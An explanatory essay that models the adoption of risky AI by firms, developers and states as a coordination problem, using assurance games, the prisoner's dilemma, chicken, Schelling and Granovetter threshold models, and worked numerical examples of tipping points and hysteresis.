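# Adopting Risky AI as a Tipping-Point Coordination Problem

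## Adopting or holding back: the games involved

Adopting a risky AI capability is often a coordination problem, because a company or government that thinks the capability too dangerous may hold back while its rivals do but adopt it once they have. Google was in roughly this position at the end of 2022. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that two Google researchers had pressed for the release of a powerful chatbot and that executives had refused, saying at least once that it fell short of company standards for safety and fairness. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within two months, Google had declared a "code red" over AI launches and proposed a "green lane" to speed up its reviews, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot based in part on the technology it had held back.

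Google first held back and then adopted. Holding back here means refraining or delaying, and adopting means building, releasing or using a capability. Whether the switch made sense depends on what Google stood to gain or lose in each case and what it expected others to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can describe this compactly.

### Who adopts what

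Ordinary firms adopt AI when they use it in their work. A bank might let software agents handle customer accounts, or it might keep the agents out for fear of what they could leak or break. Many thousands of firms face choices like this, and they answer to courts and regulators.

Developers adopt when they build or release frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Building and releasing are separate choices. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on a debate inside the two companies over whether to keep their strongest models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. A developer can also build a model but restrict its release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against making its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because of the jump in its capabilities. Less than three months later,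 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it released a public model of the same class that passes risky requests, such as those about hacking and biology, to a weaker model.

States adopt AI when they field it, for example in weapons. One scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, involves a defence minister whose laboratories already fly prototype drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment while a rival state faces the same choice, and no court can hold both states to a promise.

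### One table and two changes to it

Two actors, or players, each choose whether to adopt or hold back. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, counting everything that matters to it, including profit, security and expected harm. In this example, each actor gets 0 if both hold back. An actor that adopts gets −4 whether or not its rival also adopts, because the expected harm outweighs the earnings. An actor that holds back alone gets −10, because its rival takes its customers or threatens its security. Each cell lists the actor's payoff first and the rival's second.

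| | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −4 |
| **Actor adopts** | −4, −10 | −4, −4 |

Reading down a column shows the actor's best response, which is the choice with the highest payoff given what the rival does. If the rival holds back, the actor gets 0 by holding back and −4 by adopting, so it holds back. If the rival adopts, the actor gets −10 by holding back and −4 by adopting, so it adopts. Tables like this represent players who choose at the same time, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains. If a company has already seen its rival's release, only the right-hand column applies.

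An equilibrium is a pattern of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The table has two equilibria, a restraint equilibrium in which both players hold back and an adoption equilibrium in which both adopt. Both players prefer restraint, but once both have adopted, neither will back out alone because its payoff would drop from −4 to −10. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a fable in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

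If the first company to release captures a market large enough to outweigh the danger, the lone adopter's payoff might rise from −4 to +2 while the other payoffs stay the same. Adopting then becomes a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best response whatever the rival does, because +2 beats 0 if the rival holds back and −4 beats −10 if the rival adopts. Both companies adopt and get −4, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of the payoffs. In this setting, the order from best to worst is adopting alone, both holding back, both adopting, and holding back alone.

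If the +2 stays the same but the lone holdout's payoff rises from −10 to −3, being left behind is less bad than both adopting, and the game becomes chicken. Each player's best reply is to adopt if its rival holds back and to hold back if its rival adopts.

| Actor's payoff | Assurance | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actor adopts alone | −4 | +2 | +2 |
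| Actor holds back alone | −10 | −10 | −3 |
| Both adopt | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Gain from adopting if rival holds back | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| Gain from adopting if rival adopts | +6 | +6 | −1 |
| Equilibria | Both hold back; both adopt | Both adopt | One adopts, the other holds back |

### What restraint needs in each game

In the assurance game, an actor will hold back if it is only confident enough that its rival will too. If it puts the chance that the rival adopts at *q*, holding back has an expected payoff of −10*q* and adopting has one of −4, so it holds back as long as *q* is below 0.4. It is harder to predict which of the two equilibria people will reach, but if both sides expect restraint, they will hold back without enforcement.

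Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the situation a trust dilemma and distinguish two ways of building confidence. A commitment, such as a public promise that would be damaging to break, changes a player's payoffs, but they doubt that any realistic promise is strong enough when a state's survival is at stake. Verification lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. They argue that it can be far from perfect, because the more the two sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, the less confidence each needs.

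How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on what happens to a state that holds back alone, and the paper's examples differ widely on that. In its illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. (Read in the usual order, the printed table swaps the two lone payoffs, but the text makes the intended ranking clear.) With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. Elsewhere, Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China builds one if the United States abstains, and that considers the two disasters equally bad. In that case the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too, which would require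 very good verification.

Trusting the rival doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma played once, because an actor certain that its rival will hold back still earns 2 by adopting and 0 by holding back. The payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 2 on adopting removes this temptation and turns the game into an assurance game, while a penalty above 6 makes holding back dominant. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, written for students of world politics, treats state-imposed taxes as the only solution. Some such enforcement is necessary when the game is played only once.

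Repeating the game can also sustain restraint. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly and each follows a rule known as GRIM: hold back until the rival adopts, then adopt in every later round. Against that rule, adopting brings 2 once and −4 in every later round, while holding back brings 0 in every round, so adopting is the worse choice whenever the chance of another round is above one in three. Mutual adoption is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the players need confidence in each other, as in a stag hunt. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the same comparison and adds that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. But repetition doesn't help players who cannot see each other's moves, or who expect a single adoption to settle the contest permanently, as people do who think superintelligence would bring a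 decisive military advantage.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Both players do better under mutual restraint than under mutual adoption, yet either would break that restraint for the +2. A player therefore gains by adopting first, or at least by seeming committed to it, because a rival that believes the threat does best to hold back and accept −3. The danger is that both try this and both end up adopting. If neither can signal its intentions, the game has another equilibrium in which each adopts with probability two thirds, so both adopt four times in nine. Reassurance that a rival will hold back encourages restraint in the assurance game but adoption in chicken.

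### Which game describes AI

Writers on AI races disagree about which game describes them. *GT-HarmBench* classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation brings the highest growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it, arguing that racing raises the risks, brings smaller benefits than its supporters suppose and makes opponents more likely to race. Much of the disagreement is about the payoff to a lone adopter. The game is an assurance game if winning alone with a hurried and poorly understood system is worse than nobody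 having one, and a prisoner's dilemma if winning alone is better and being left behind is the worst outcome.

Developers' statements seldom show whether they face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic warned in its February 2026 safety policy that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong mitigations, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This warning is only about holding back alone, which is equally bad in both games.

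A company's behavior while its rivals are still holding back is better evidence. Google kept its chatbot from the public when no rival had a comparable hit, which fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which Google would have released first. The match is imperfect, though, because Fox Business describes executives who worried about Google's reputation and search advertising as well as safety. Google also learned from ChatGPT's success how much the public wanted such a product, so its own estimate of the payoffs may simply have changed.

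OpenAI's conduct in 2026 doesn't easily fit either of those two games. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, and in September declined to release a version, GPT-6.1 Astra, that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Anthropic already had its new model on sale. OpenAI may have expected to lose little by waiting, as in chicken, or it may have judged the harm to itself so large that holding back was the better choice whatever anyone else did, in which case there was no dilemma to solve.

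### Complements and substitutes

The gain from adopting is the payoff of adopting minus the payoff of holding back. A rival's adoption raises that gain from −4 to +6 in the assurance game and from +2 to +6 in the prisoner's dilemma. In both games adoption is a strategic complement, meaning that it becomes more attractive when others adopt. In chicken the gain falls from +2 to −1, so adoption is a strategic substitute, which becomes less attractive when others adopt. A bank whose competitors all answer customers within seconds has more reason to install the same AI. A start-up that finds ten rivals already selling the service it had planned may have less reason to go ahead.

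Complements alone do not produce two stable outcomes, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. The gain must also begin below zero and end above it.

The same test works for larger groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a many-player stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice when most others cooperate, and a many-player chicken, in which it is better when few others do. In other group dilemmas, the better choice does not depend on how many others cooperate. In the standard public goods game, where players pay into a common pot, the advantage of keeping one's money stays the same however many others contribute. On an overgrazed common, an extra cow gains its owner more when the neighbours keep theirs away, so grazing is a substitute even though every herdsman prefers to graze. Only the stag hunt pattern can give a group a tipping point, where adoption starts to spread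 by itself.

### Private and shared risk

The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses private risk, which is harm that falls only on the actor that adopts. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which brings 1 unit of progress, and unsafe development, which brings 1.5. Unsafe choices raise a company's risk of losing all its earnings in a random draw at the end, but its loss does not affect its rival's earnings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the expected totals for a race of this kind. Each company expects 59 points if both always play safe and 68 × (1 − *p*) if neither ever does, where *p* is the largest risk a company can build up. The companies therefore do better if both always play unsafe than if both always play safe until *p* passes about 13%, and they face a dilemma only above that level.

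Shared risk is the risk of harm to everyone, regardless of who adopts the AI. For example, a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would also harm countries that had chosen not to build one.

The assurance table fits both kinds. If the 4 is private harm, then the lone holdout's 10 is all lost business or security. If the 4 is shared harm, the lone holdout suffers it like everyone else and loses another 6 in position. The difference shows when the harm gets worse. Once private harm passes 10, an adopter does worse than a lone holdout, holding back becomes dominant and the adoption equilibrium disappears. Shared harm has no such effect if a single adopter is enough to bring it about. The lone holdout still ends up 6 below an adopter, so the best reply to adoption is adoption, however terrible the harm. (If each further adopter adds a danger of its own, a holdout does avert something,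 and restraint can pay even alone.)

A greater shared harm does mean that an actor needs less confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. With a shared harm of *h*, an actor holds back as long as it thinks the chance of its rival adopting is below *h*/(*h* + 6). That limit is 0.4 when *h* is 4, and 0.9 when *h* is 54.

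## How individual thresholds add up to a tipping point

With more than two actors, each actor's best reply depends on how many others have adopted, and some actors need to see more adopters than others do before they join. A start-up with little to lose may adopt as soon as one rival has, while a closely supervised bank may wait until most of its competitors have. The adoption share, written *x*, is the fraction of the relevant actors that have adopted. An actor's threshold is the share at which it switches to adopting. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how the mix of thresholds in a group determines what the group does.

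### Helmets and neighbourhoods

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with professional hockey players who went without helmets even though many thought it foolish. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, others feared ridicule, and one said he wore none "because the other guys don't", adding that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Schelling plots the payoff of each choice against the number of people making it. If each choice is better when most others make it, there are two equilibria, as in the assurance game, and people can get stuck at the worse one. In a footnote, he suggests that carrying weapons might work the same way, since a person may prefer to be armed only if everyone else is. He wonders whether this also applies to nations and nuclear weapons.

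Two years earlier, in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) modelled a neighbourhood where Black and white people would live as long as the other group did not outnumber their own by more than a personal limit. In one version there are 100 white people and 50 Black people. The most tolerant in each group accept being outnumbered two to one, the median person accepts equal numbers, and the least tolerant accept nobody from the other group. Twenty-five of each would be content living together, but that mixture attracts newcomers until one group begins to dominate. The least tolerant members of the other group then leave, which worsens the ratio for those who stay. The neighbourhood is stable only when it is all white or all Black.

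People already used "tipping" to describe white residents leaving a neighborhood once enough Black residents had moved in, and a common estimate put the limit of white tolerance in some cities at 20%. Schelling found that the tipping point would usually be quite different from the typical person's limit.

### How one person can stop a riot

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join a single rioter, and so on up to a person with a threshold of 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so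 the riot stops at one person.

The two crowds are almost identical, yet newspapers would report a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what people want from what a group does. An industry that has adopted a risky technology may therefore contain few companies that were eager for it, and an industry that is holding back may be only slightly more cautious.

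Crowds with the same average threshold can end up with very different numbers of rioters. Granovetter also gave the 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation, a measure of spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to about six. Just past that point, the number jumps to nearly 100.

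### The curve and its crossings

To calculate such outcomes, Granovetter used the function *F*(*x*), the fraction of actors whose threshold is at most *x*. If 60% have joined, the participants next period will be everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. So if the share is *x* now, it will be *F*(*x*) next period, *F*(*F*(*x*)) the period after, and so on.

On a graph, *F* is a curve that rises from left to right, and a 45-degree line marks the points where next period's share equals this period's. Adoption grows where the curve is above the line, shrinks where it is below, and stays constant only where the two meet. Schelling's 1973 paper contains essentially the same diagram.

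Whether a group stays at a crossing depends on the slope of the curve there, called the response slope. This is the amount by which adoption rises next period when the share adopting now rises by one unit. If the share is a small distance *d* from the crossing, next period it will be about *d* times the slope away. A crossing with a slope of one half is stable, because the distance halves every period and the group returns to the crossing. If the slope is 2, the distance doubles every period, so the group moves away and the crossing is unstable.

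*Threshold Models* (2009), a textbook chapter, gives an example of a stable crossing. A quarter of the group always takes part, an eighth never does, and *F*(*x*) = 1/4 + (5/8)*x*. The curve crosses the line at two thirds with a slope of 5/8. Participation that starts at 10% rises to 31%, 45% and 53%, and eventually settles at 67%. It would also settle there if it started at 100%. This group has no tipping point, because a tipping point, or critical share, is an unstable crossing with a stable outcome on either side.

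### A worked example

Suppose that holding back costs an actor 10*x*, for instance because its customers leave for those that have adopted. It costs nothing if nobody has adopted and 10 if everyone else has. Adopting brings a gain *g* of 2, minus a private risk cost *h* that differs between actors and ranges evenly from 4 to 8. An actor adopts when 2 − *h* is greater than −10*x*, or in other words when

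2 + 10*x* > *h*.

An actor in the middle of the range, with *h* at 6, has the payoffs of the assurance game in the previous section and a threshold of 40%. Thresholds run from 20% for the boldest actor to 60% for the most cautious.

At a share of *x*, the adopters are the actors whose *h* lies between 4 and 2 + 10*x*. Since the whole range is 4 wide, they make up the fraction

*F*(*x*) = (10*x* − 2)/4,

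where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. *F*(0) is 0 and *F*(1) is 1, and the curve is flat at both ends, so universal restraint and universal adoption are both stable. In between, the curve crosses the line where 4*x* = 10*x* − 2, which gives *x* = 1/3. The slope there is 2.5, so the crossing is unstable and one third is the critical share. Two groups that start on either side of it soon have nothing in common.

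| Period | Group starting at 30% | Group starting at 36% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 36% |
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 75% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

The critical share is lower than the typical threshold of 40%, which illustrates Schelling's point about tolerance. A group can tip while most of its members still think too few others have adopted to justify joining them.

Everyone loses when this group tips. Each actor gets 0 under universal restraint and 2 − *h*, which is between −6 and −2, under universal adoption. As in the two-player game, nobody gains by backing out alone. The thresholds alone would not reveal this loss, because they show only when an actor switches, not how much it likes the final outcome. Granovetter illustrated the difference with interviews of delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to break the law but joined in because they would have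 lost status by refusing.

The spread of risk costs matters here as it did in the riot. If *h* ranged evenly from 0 to 12, its average would still be 6, but one actor in six would adopt even if no one else had. *F*(*x*) becomes (10*x* + 2)/12, which is above *x* everywhere below 1, so the group moves steadily to full adoption. A few actors with low risk costs can therefore lead the whole group to adopt, even if no one would have adopted had everyone's risk cost been average.

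### Why adoption is harder to undo than to prevent

With the other numbers unchanged, the critical share falls as adopting becomes more profitable. For any gain *g*, *F*(*x*) = (*g* + 10*x* − 4)/4, and the critical share is (4 − *g*)/6 as long as that lies between 0 and 1.

| Gain from adopting, *g* | Critical share | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | None | Restraint |
| 0 | 67% | Restraint and adoption |
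| 2 | 33% | Restraint and adoption |
| 3.4 | 10% | Restraint and adoption |
| 5 | None | Adoption |

If no one has adopted, that lasts until *g* rises above 4, when the boldest actor, whose *h* is 4, would adopt alone. If everyone has adopted, the most cautious actor, whose *h* is 8, gets *g* − 8 by continuing and −10 by being the only one to hold back, so it stops only when *g* falls below −2. When *g* is between −2 and 4, where the group ends up depends on where it started.

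Suppose the group is holding back and a better product raises *g* from 2 to 4.4. The share adopting rises to 10%, then 35%, then 97.5%, then 100%. If *g* later drops back to 2, everyone keeps adopting, because universal adoption is stable at 2. Adoption would unravel only if *g* fell below −2. At −2.4, the most cautious tenth would leave first, and the share adopting would fall to 90%, then 65%, then 2.5%, then zero. This property is called hysteresis, meaning that undoing a change takes a larger push than preventing it would have. When *g* reached 4.4, a tax on adopting of slightly more than 0.4 would have kept everyone out, but once everyone has adopted, the tax has to exceed 6.4 to reverse adoption.

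The outcome depends on history over a range of *g* that is 6 wide. This width is the 10 that a lone holdout loses minus the gap of 4 between the boldest and most cautious actors' risk costs. If risk costs were spread over more than 10, the response slope would be below 1. Each value of *g* would then have a single stable outcome, and lowering *g* would bring adoption back down along the same path it rose. Hysteresis occurs only if actors are similar enough, or pressure from rivals is strong enough, to keep the slope above 1.

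There is little warning before restraint collapses, because the number of adopters doesn't show how close the group is to tipping. The adoption share is zero both when *g* is 0 and when *g* is 3.9, but two thirds of the actors would have to adopt to tip the group in the first case, and fewer than one in fifty in the second.

Actors can also escape universal adoption together, without any change in *g*. If *g* is 2 and more than two thirds of them stopped at once, the share still adopting would fall below one third and the rest would stop too. Heal and Kunreuther trace the results of Schelling, Granovetter and others to the way people's choices reinforce each other, and show more generally that a group stuck in a worse equilibrium can tip to one that is better for everyone.

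### Few actors and large ones

A smooth curve describes thousands of firms better than a handful of AI developers. In a small group, whether anyone has the threshold needed to keep adoption spreading depends on chance. Granovetter drew crowds of 100 at random from a large population with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99%. In 37% of such crowds, nobody is willing to start a riot. In another 14%, exactly one person is willing, but nobody will join a lone rioter. More than half of the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, although everyone in the full population would end up rioting. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) calculates how this uncertainty shrinks as groups grow and finds that, near a jump like the one at 12.2, seemingly identical groups can still end up very differently.

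In a very small group, it also matters which firm adopts first. Suppose five firms have risk costs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, each gains 2 by adopting, and holding back costs a firm 2.5 for each rival that has adopted. If the firm with a risk cost of 6 releases a system by mistake and cannot withdraw it, the firm at 4 adopts too, because 2 + 2.5 is more than 4. Once two firms have adopted, holding back costs 5, and the firm at 5 adopts. Once three have, it costs 7.5, and the last two adopt. If the firm at 4 had made the mistake instead, no other firm would have followed, because 2 + 2.5 is less than 5, the lowest risk cost among its rivals.

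Larger actors need more weight. Schelling suggested treating someone with twice the influence and twice the sensitivity as two people who always act together. If *x* in the worked example measures market share, a single company with more than 20% of the market can tip a field of small firms by adopting permanently. The critical share of one third is higher because it assumes that early adopters can change their minds. If the large company cannot, *x* stays above 20%, the level at which the boldest small firms start to adopt. A large company can also prevent widespread adoption. If one with more than 40% of the market never adopts, *x* cannot reach the 60% that the most cautious small firms require, and any other firms that adopt eventually reverse their decision.

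### Influence through a network

So far every actor has responded to the whole group, but a company may watch only its closest competitors. Granovetter modeled uneven influence by counting friends double. In his example, a person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 and would stay out if he counted everyone equally. But if 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, counting friends twice raises the share to 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. In simulations of the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, ties like these usually stopped the riot early, and the most common result was a single rioter.

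In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts published a model in which actors respond only to their neighbours in a network. As *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* describes it, a few actors start as adopters, each of the others adopts once the fraction of its neighbours that have adopted exceeds its threshold, and nobody switches back. *Local cascades induced global contagion* describes Watts's three types of actor. Innovators adopt unprompted, vulnerable actors need only one neighbour to have adopted, and stable actors need more than one. One adopter among an actor's *k* neighbours is a share of 1/*k*, so the actor is vulnerable if its threshold is at most 1/*k*. Actors with more neighbours are harder to move because each neighbour is a smaller share of the total.

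A single adopter can start a cascade through a large random network only if vulnerable actors are linked to enough other vulnerable actors. The tipping condition in *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* amounts to each newly converted actor converting at least one more on average. If everyone has three neighbours, a new adopter has two left to influence, so more than half of all actors must be vulnerable. If enough actors adopt at the start, a large cascade can happen at any threshold.

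The worked example behaves differently on such a network. With *g* at 2 and three neighbours each, a third of actors are vulnerable, meaning their thresholds are at most one third. Each new adopter converts an average of about 0.67 others, so the spread dies out. With *g* at 3, thresholds run from 10% to 50%, 58% of actors are vulnerable, and each new adopter converts an average of about 1.17 others. One adopter among thousands can then start a large cascade. If all actors watched the whole group, restraint at the same *g* would survive as long as fewer than a sixth of them adopted. The network makes restraint more fragile because one adopter is a third of what each of its neighbours sees, however large the group is.

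Networks can also leave adoption incomplete. According to *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019), Granovetter's model usually predicts that nobody or everybody will act when it uses the threshold distributions researchers often assume, which is unrealistic. The paper instead derives thresholds from links between people. These thresholds are more widely spread, and the group can settle with only some of the undecided taking part.

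### What the model leaves out

Actors in these models are myopic: they respond to the current share and ignore where it is heading. Schelling acknowledged this limit, noting that white residents who expected a neighbourhood to change might leave early if they would lose money or get stuck by waiting. The tipping point would then be the number of arrivals that convinced people change was coming, which could be much smaller than the number that would drive them out directly. An AI developer that needs two years to build a system has a similar reason to start before its rivals have finished.

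The models also assume that actors know the current share. Schelling observed that if people hide their weapons, nobody knows how many others are armed. Granovetter considered a case in which people who have adopted something keep quiet about it, so others hold back even though their thresholds have been passed. A laboratory that uses a powerful model only internally is hard to count, so its rivals may respond to a rumour about *x* instead of its true value.

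Treating thresholds as fixed is also a simplification. Granovetter argued only that thresholds often stay the same long enough for a group to settle, and he noted that the arrival of police at a riot would change them. With AI, the spread of adoption may reveal how dangerous a system is. The critical share in the worked example is one third. It would rise to one half if an accident raised every actor's *h* by 1, and fall to one sixth if early adopters came to no harm and everyone lowered *h* by 1.

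Finally, the threshold model covers only yes-or-no choices in which each actor switches at most once as the share of adopters rises. Granovetter's counterexample is a restaurant that people avoid when it is empty, enter as it fills, and avoid again when it is too crowded. If many people have two such switching points, the group may never settle. Schelling found that adding an intermediate option can move a group from one extreme to the other, even if nobody stays with that option. It is attractive when few people have moved, and once many have chosen it, the next step becomes attractive too. Releasing a model to selected customers could be such an intermediate option between holding it back and releasing it generally.

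Measuring thresholds is possible but difficult. Granovetter reports a test by David Dozier on the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated women's thresholds from their personal characteristics in 18 villages and used the estimates to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model did far better than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics may have been measured after the women had adopted family planning. Frontier AI developers are too few for anyone to estimate their thresholds this way.

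## Why holding back costs more as others adopt

The worked example assumed that an actor that holds back loses 10*x*, which rises with the adoption share. Whether real actors face such a loss depends on how one actor's adoption affects another's payoffs. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) points out that an action can harm everyone else without giving them more reason to copy it. Adoption is a strategic complement only if it harms actors that hold back more than those that adopt.

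### Lost customers and lost standing

Losing customers to adopters doesn't always strengthen a firm's incentive to adopt AI. Suppose four equal firms divide spending of 100 in proportion to their output, and AI doubles a firm's output. The last column assumes that a firm must close, and earns nothing, if its revenue falls below 18.

| Rivals that have adopted | Revenue if the firm holds back | Revenue if it adopts | Gain from adopting | Gain if low revenue forces closure |
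|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 20 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 28.6 | 11.9 | 28.6 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 25 | 10.7 | 25 |

When a firm faces no threat of closure, it gains less from adopting as more rivals adopt, because customers are harder to win from stronger rivals. When closure is a threat, the gain jumps once two rivals have adopted, because adopting then saves the whole business. If adopting also brings an expected private harm of 20, the firm holds back when at most one rival has adopted and adopts when two or more have. It is therefore an equilibrium for all four firms to hold back, and also for all four to adopt.

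Other people's choices affect standing more directly. Schelling's hockey players feared ridicule, which gets worse as fewer people share one's choice. Dasdan argues that chemical weapons bring disgrace while leading in AI brings prestige, so restraint in AI can look like weakness. The same pressure could encourage restraint if almost everyone in an industry held back and a lone adopter looked reckless.

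### Network externalities

A product has a network externality when its value to each user depends on how many other people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe three ways this happens. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, a computer that sells well attracts more software, and a popular make of car has more mechanics who can repair it. A company that adopts AI late might benefit similarly by hiring people who learned to manage AI agents elsewhere and buying tools that earlier demand made worth developing.

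In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the buyer's basic valuation and *v*(*y*) is the extra value of a network of *y* users. Buyers must guess *y* before buying, and in equilibrium they guess correctly. Suppose two firms sell incompatible products that cost nothing to make, basic valuations range evenly up to 1, and *v*(*y*) is 2√*y*. If buyers expect the firms to share the market equally, each sells 1 unit at a price of 1. If buyers expect only one firm to attract users, that firm sells about 1.87 units at a price of about 1.87, and the other would have to pay people to take its product. If the products are compatible, all users belong to one network and there is only one equilibrium. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society.

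In the same year, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied two firms deciding whether to leave an old standard for a new one. When neither knows how much the other wants to switch, a very keen firm switches at once, while a moderately keen one switches only if the other has gone first. If both are moderately keen, neither switches, although both would be better off if they did. This delay would be welcome if the old standard were holding back from a dangerous technology, but one very keen firm could end it by switching first and leading the other to follow.

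W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model shows how chance can decide between two technologies. Buyers arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. Suppose half the buyers prefer A by 2 points, the other half prefer B by 2 points, and each previous user adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once B is more than 20 users ahead, even buyers who prefer A choose B, an effect economists call lock-in. A random run of buyers will eventually give one technology such a lead, and it may not be the one that would have served everyone better in the long run.

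### The dispute over lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. In 1990 they re-examined its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. They also argue that many supposed network externalities are not market failures. If more computer sales make chips cheaper, computer buyers benefit through an ordinary price change, and any inefficiency is in the chip market. A network's owner can also set prices that reflect each new user's value to the others. They add that falling technology prices are often due more to technical progress than to the number of users.

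In a survey of the field, Farrell and Klemperer reply that competition between incompatible products often tips to a monopoly, which is then hard, often too hard, for newcomers to challenge. Dominant firms can profit from incompatibility even when it is inefficient, so firms probably choose it too often. This argument is about incentives and doesn't include the proven cases of harm that Liebowitz and Margolis ask for.

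The dispute matters more for deciding whether a market has failed than for explaining tipping. Cheaper tools raise the next company's gain from adopting, even if the price fell for efficient reasons. If everyone adopts a dangerous technology, its dangers cause the harm, whether or not it displaced a better standard.

Users can often switch AI models easily, so they are less likely to become locked in to one company's model. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, models that work with the same tools and skills are compatible, so the relevant network is everyone who uses AI. Each new user makes AI in general more attractive without tying anyone to a particular supplier. Giving up AI is much harder than switching models. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, note that automation involves large sunk costs and is hard to reverse. A company that has dismissed its customer service staff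 can change AI suppliers more easily than it can rebuild the department.

The effect is less certain for developers. Dasdan argues that network effects, data and talent give the first developer to reach advanced AI an enormous advantage. But he also argues that DeepSeek's release of strong reasoning models in early 2025 showed how quickly rivals can catch up. If leads are short, a developer gains less by adopting alone and loses less by waiting.

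### Learning, insecurity and risks already taken

A technology's popularity can make adopting it look safer. Katz and Shapiro mention in a footnote that popular products are easier to find out about and that buyers may treat market share as a sign of quality. That sign can mislead when firms adopt for fear of losing customers to rivals, because their adoption is then little evidence that the technology is safe.

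The security dilemma gives states a further reason to follow each other. One state's effort to protect itself threatens its neighbours, which arm in response until all are less secure. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt. In the stag hunt version, each military capability a rival gains can push a state that was holding back toward arming.

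When a risk is shared, the case for abstaining can also weaken as others adopt. Suppose each developer that adopts gains 7 but has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every developer loses 100. The first adopter would add 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, for an expected loss to itself of 10, so it holds back. If four others have already adopted, a fifth adds only 6.6 points, because there is already a 34% chance that catastrophe will happen anyway. Its expected loss is then 6.6, less than the benefit of 7, so it adopts even though its system is no safer than the first.

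### Reasons to hold back as others adopt

That result depends on the first adopter adding the most danger. If regulators could contain accidents at two laboratories but not at three, the first two could adopt at little risk, and the third would have a strong reason not to adopt. Each laboratory would then want to be among the first two and let the others hold back, as in the game of chicken.

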